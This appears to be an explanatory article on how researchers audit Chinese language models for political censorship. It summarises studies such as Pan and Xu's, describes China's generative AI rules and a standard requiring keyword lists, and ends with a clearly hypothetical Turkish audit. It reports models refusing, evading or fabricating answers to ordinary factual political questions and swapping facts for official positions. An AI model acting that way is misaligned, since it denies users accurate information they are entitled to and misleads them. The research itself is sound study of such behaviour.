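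When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models' refusal gap between China and the foreign democracy fell from about 62 points to about 20. The models had not become that much more helpful, because deflections, such as advice to use official channels, rose from 2% of political answers in English to 23% in Chinese.

The subject of a question can affect a model's answer more than the country it asks about. For *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), the Slovak think tank CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 37 countries and entities. Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 often answered questions about human rights or political opposition anywhere in the world by reciting China's official positions. They rarely did this for questions about food and geography, except when the questions concerned Taiwan. An auditor should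 therefore vary the country and the subject of a question separately.

Comparing sensitive questions with harmless ones works best when they are otherwise alike. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) pairs questions about the Tiananmen killings with questions about Kent State University, where American soldiers shot student protesters in 1970. If a model discusses only Kent State, a general tendency to avoid describing violence against protesters probably isn't the reason. The model might still have less information about Tiananmen than about Kent State in the language of the test.

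Overall refusal rates can also hide differences that an auditor looking for a cause would find in a breakdown by topic. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), DeepSeek refused 2.5% of prompts in English and 2.7% in Chinese. It more often refused prompts about free speech and liberalism in China when asked in English, and prompts about the persecution of intellectuals and suffering under communist rule when asked in Chinese.

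### Pan and Xu's comparison of Chinese and American models

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, *PNAS Nexus*, 2026) is the best-known attempt to separate the effects of regulation from those of training text. Pan and Xu tested four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five American ones (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and an "uncensored" version of Llama 2). Most dated from 2023, but DeepSeek and GPT-4o were from 2025.

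The 145 questions all followed the pattern "Please tell me about the reporter Gao Yu". The researchers took the subjects from events that China had censored on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. Each model had 100 conversations, except Ernie Bot, which had fewer. Every conversation included all the questions in a new random order, which matters because one refusal in a conversation might make the next more likely. All the models except Ernie Bot also received the questions in English.

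With Chinese prompts, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Every model tested in both languages refused more often in Chinese than in English, but these gaps were much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models.

The study translated English replies into Chinese, then counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a Chinese keyword such as "sorry" or "I cannot" and was no longer than 100 characters. This method agreed with human and LLM judgements more than 90% of the time. The keywords also included "I do not know", so some of the counted refusals may be failures of recall. Longer deflections would not count. If they are as common in Chinese as Liu and colleagues found, the language gap in availability is larger than Pan and Xu measured.

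They also counted "completely inaccurate" replies, which left out the key parts of a correct answer. The rate was 6–10% for the GPT models, about 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM, and about 22% for DeepSeek. BaiChuan answered only 40% of the questions, so if the rate is a share of all replies, about a fifth of its actual answers were completely inaccurate.

These replies took three forms:

- In a refutation, the model disputed the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one replied that no official information in China identified him as an activist, and added that China is a country ruled by law.
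- In an evasion, it left out the main point. A reply about internet censorship never mentioned the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and described the government as managing the internet lawfully.
- In a fabrication, it invented facts. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

The fabrication is the hardest to attribute, because either poor recall or training to avoid Liu could have produced it.

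Even with refusals excluded, the Chinese models' replies were also shorter on average than the American models', but GPT-4o accounts for much of the difference. In the Pan and Xu supplement, the Chinese models' remaining replies average roughly 360 characters, compared with about 390 for the American models other than GPT-4o and nearly 1,000 for GPT-4o.

To test whether Chinese models were worse or more cautious in general, the researchers looked separately at 30 less sensitive topics, including Xi Jinping, the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and China's law against domestic violence. The Chinese models refused much less often on these topics, and the gap with the American models narrowed. BaiChuan refused most often on democratic movements, then on ethnic issues and protests, and very rarely on leaders and policies.

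Pan and Xu argue from these results that differences in training text, technology or market demand can't fully explain the censorship, and that regulation may be an important factor. They don't claim to have shown that regulation caused it.

### China's rules for generative AI

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They exempt models that companies or universities develop but do not offer to that public. Providers must "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and may not generate content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity or social stability.

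Providers are legally responsible, as producers, for what their services generate. When they discover illegal content, they must stop generating it, correct the model through further training and report it to the authorities. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from. Penalties range from warnings to suspension of the service, and violations that are also crimes can be prosecuted.

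A national standard in force since November 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), attaches numbers to these duties:

| Part of the system | Requirement or recommended test |
|---|---|
| Sources of training text | Reject a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy" |
| Training text | Filter all of it before use |
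| The model's own output | At least 90% acceptable, before any outside processing |
| Questions the model should refuse | Refuse at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | Refuse at most 5% |
| Keyword list | At least 10,000 entries, with weekly updates |

"Illegal and unhealthy" text includes anything that harms the national image. The test questions must cover every language the service supports, so a developer can't comply by restricting only the Chinese version. Because the 90% requirement applies to the model's unprocessed output, a filter alone isn't enough either. CSET, the American research centre that published the English translation, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements are.

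The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, image and history. Developers therefore have a reason to replace refusals on these subjects with officially acceptable answers. The model would then answer more of these questions, but the framing might be worse.

Developers appear to be changing their training text as well as their filters. Pan and Xu quote a 2025 report in which China's internet regulator said BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict standards for collecting web pages. According to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), the regulator reported that the companies behind Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot had tightened their review of training text and output. That campaign also targeted impersonation and vulgar content, so some of the extra review is not about politics.

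### Does regulation outweigh training text?

Asking many questions over many conversations makes each model's refusal rate precise, but it doesn't increase the number of developers being compared. If a model's origin made no difference, there would be a 1 in 126 chance that the four Chinese models had the four highest refusal rates of the nine. But the five American models all come from OpenAI or derive from Meta's Llama 2. Counting each company once leaves four Chinese companies and two American ones, which raises the probability to 1 in 15, or about 7%.

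A study's conclusion can depend on which models it includes. Liu and colleagues compared refusals of political requests with refusals of other harmful requests of similar severity. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger for political requests. That 18.4-point difference could easily be chance (p = 0.24), and it disappeared without GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Their keyword swap is more convincing because it compares each model with itself. It shows that Chinese models treat China differently, but not why.

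A larger problem is that comparing languages may not rule out training text as the cause. Pan and Xu reason that if training text were responsible, Chinese prompts should produce many more refusals than English ones. This would follow if each model drew only on text in the language of the question. But a Chinese developer may have removed forbidden material from both its Chinese and English text, and models carry some of what they learn across languages. Training text could then produce a large gap between developers and a small one between languages, which is the pattern the study found.

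The translations may also have narrowed the language gap. Several English questions listed in the supplement use harsher terms than the Chinese originals. "The 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and massacre" is "the June Fourth incident" in Chinese, and "the Great Chinese Famine" is "the three years of difficulty". If the harsher wording made the models more likely to refuse in English, a closer translation would have produced a larger gap.

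The 30 less sensitive topics don't clearly separate the two explanations either. The researchers chose them partly by checking that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, returned information about them. Topics that pass this check also have more Chinese text for a model to learn from, so fewer refusals on them could mean that companies had no reason to block them or that the models knew more about them. The result is better evidence against general technical weakness, which should affect all topics.

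Release dates add little evidence about the causes. ChatGLM refused far less than the other Chinese models, and its tested version is based on one from before the 2023 rules. But it is a single model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins might explain the difference.

The form of the refusals is the strongest reason to doubt that training text alone causes them. A model can learn to write favourably about a government from newspapers that praise it, but those newspapers contain few examples of an assistant apologising and declining to answer. Models mostly learn to refuse in post-training, and filters outside the model also impose refusals. Regulation gives Chinese companies an obvious motive to use both methods. It probably explains much of the gap in refusals, but its effects overlap with those of training text when the rules specify which text developers must remove.

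### Refusals and favourable answers

The evidence that political slant enters through training text concerns how favourable answers are. Waight and colleagues showed in an experiment with Llama that training on state news could make answers more favourable. Pan and Xu mainly measured whether models answered at all. GPT-4o refused none of the Chinese questions in Pan and Xu's study, yet its answers about China were more favourable in Chinese than in English.

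Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested nine open-weight models that accept images and text, seven of them Chinese. They asked the models about politically sensitive photographs and people. LLM judges checked each reply for refusal and for framing that advanced the Chinese government's account, and the two outcomes moved in opposite directions.

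| | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 4.9% | 3.4% |
| Framing in line with the government, all models | 5.9% | 16.0% |
| Same, Chinese models | 7.1% | 18.7% |
| Same, other models | 1.6% | 6.4% |

Favourable framing was more common in every model, including the two from outside China, when prompts were in Chinese. The difference between models from China and the others was less certain. It ranged from 1.6-fold to 3.2-fold depending on the judge and was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. Refusals showed almost the reverse pattern, with a model's origin mattering more than the prompt's language. The framing rates are probably too low, because the judges missed more than half of the cases that most human raters identified.

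Yang and colleagues also compared four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. Refusals fell from 9.0% in the oldest to 4.6% in the newest, while favourable framing rose from 4.8% to 33.0%. An auditor who measured only refusals would have reported that Qwen was becoming more open. The generations differ in size and design, so the cause of the change is uncertain.

Other tests have found large language gaps in what Chinese models write. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. In the CEIAS test, 24% of answers on the ten worst topics in English and 59% in Chinese substantially replaced the requested information with Chinese official positions, but for Qwen 3.5 the share was about 14% in both languages. CEIAS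 asked each question once, through an intermediary, and used Claude as the judge, so the exact rates are uncertain. But all four developers work under the same rules, so the rules alone can't explain why three of the models had a large language gap and Qwen had none.

Training text better explains favourable framing that also appears in American models, while regulation better explains refusals that are mostly confined to Chinese ones. Favourable answers from Chinese models could come from either, since a company can train a model to give the official account.

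### An invented gap

Suppose an auditor asks an open-weight model 200 questions about Turkish politics, each in English and Turkish. On the company's website, the model answers 184 in English and 136 in Turkish, a gap of 24 percentage points. The auditor then works through the table.

| Test | Answered in English | Answered in Turkish | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 184 | 136 | 24 points |
| API | 186 | 160 | 13 points |
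| Downloaded weights | 186 | 160 | 13 points |
| Downloaded weights, harmless questions | 197 | 195 | 1 point |
| Downloaded weights, Turkey replaced by Chile | 188 | 182 | 3 points |

On the website, 24 Turkish questions and two English ones received the same apology, word for word. All 26 got answers through the API. A filter on the website therefore accounts for 11 of the 24 points.

The other 13 points remain in the downloaded weights, so the filter can't be responsible for them. In Turkish, the model answers harmless questions and most political questions about Chile, which rules out a general weakness in the language. For each of the 40 questions that the downloaded model did not answer in Turkish, the auditor gives the base model the opening of a Turkish news report on the same subject. The base model continues 30 of the reports with the correct fact. The model can therefore recall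 most of the facts it fails to give, and refusals learned in post-training are the most likely explanation. Poor recall may explain the other ten.

The auditor also finds a difference in framing. Judges consider the Turkish answer more favourable to Turkey's government for 66% of the 155 questions that the downloaded model answered in both languages. The base model's continuations and answers from two unrelated developers' models show the same tendency, and a second translation of the questions barely changes the result. These findings suggest that the difference comes from the training text. They are stronger evidence than the language pattern that 11 models shared in the earlier study, because every model in that study received the same translations.

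But the Turkish text might contain more praise of the government or fewer of the facts that would embarrass it. To find out, the auditor adds the main facts to each question in both languages and repeats the comparison. The Turkish answer is now more favourable 57% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 65%. At 50%, missing facts would explain the whole difference in framing, while at 65% they would explain almost none of it. More questions would narrow the interval. Even if missing facts were the cause, the auditor would need the developer's corpus to learn whether Turkish websites never published the facts or the developer filtered them out.
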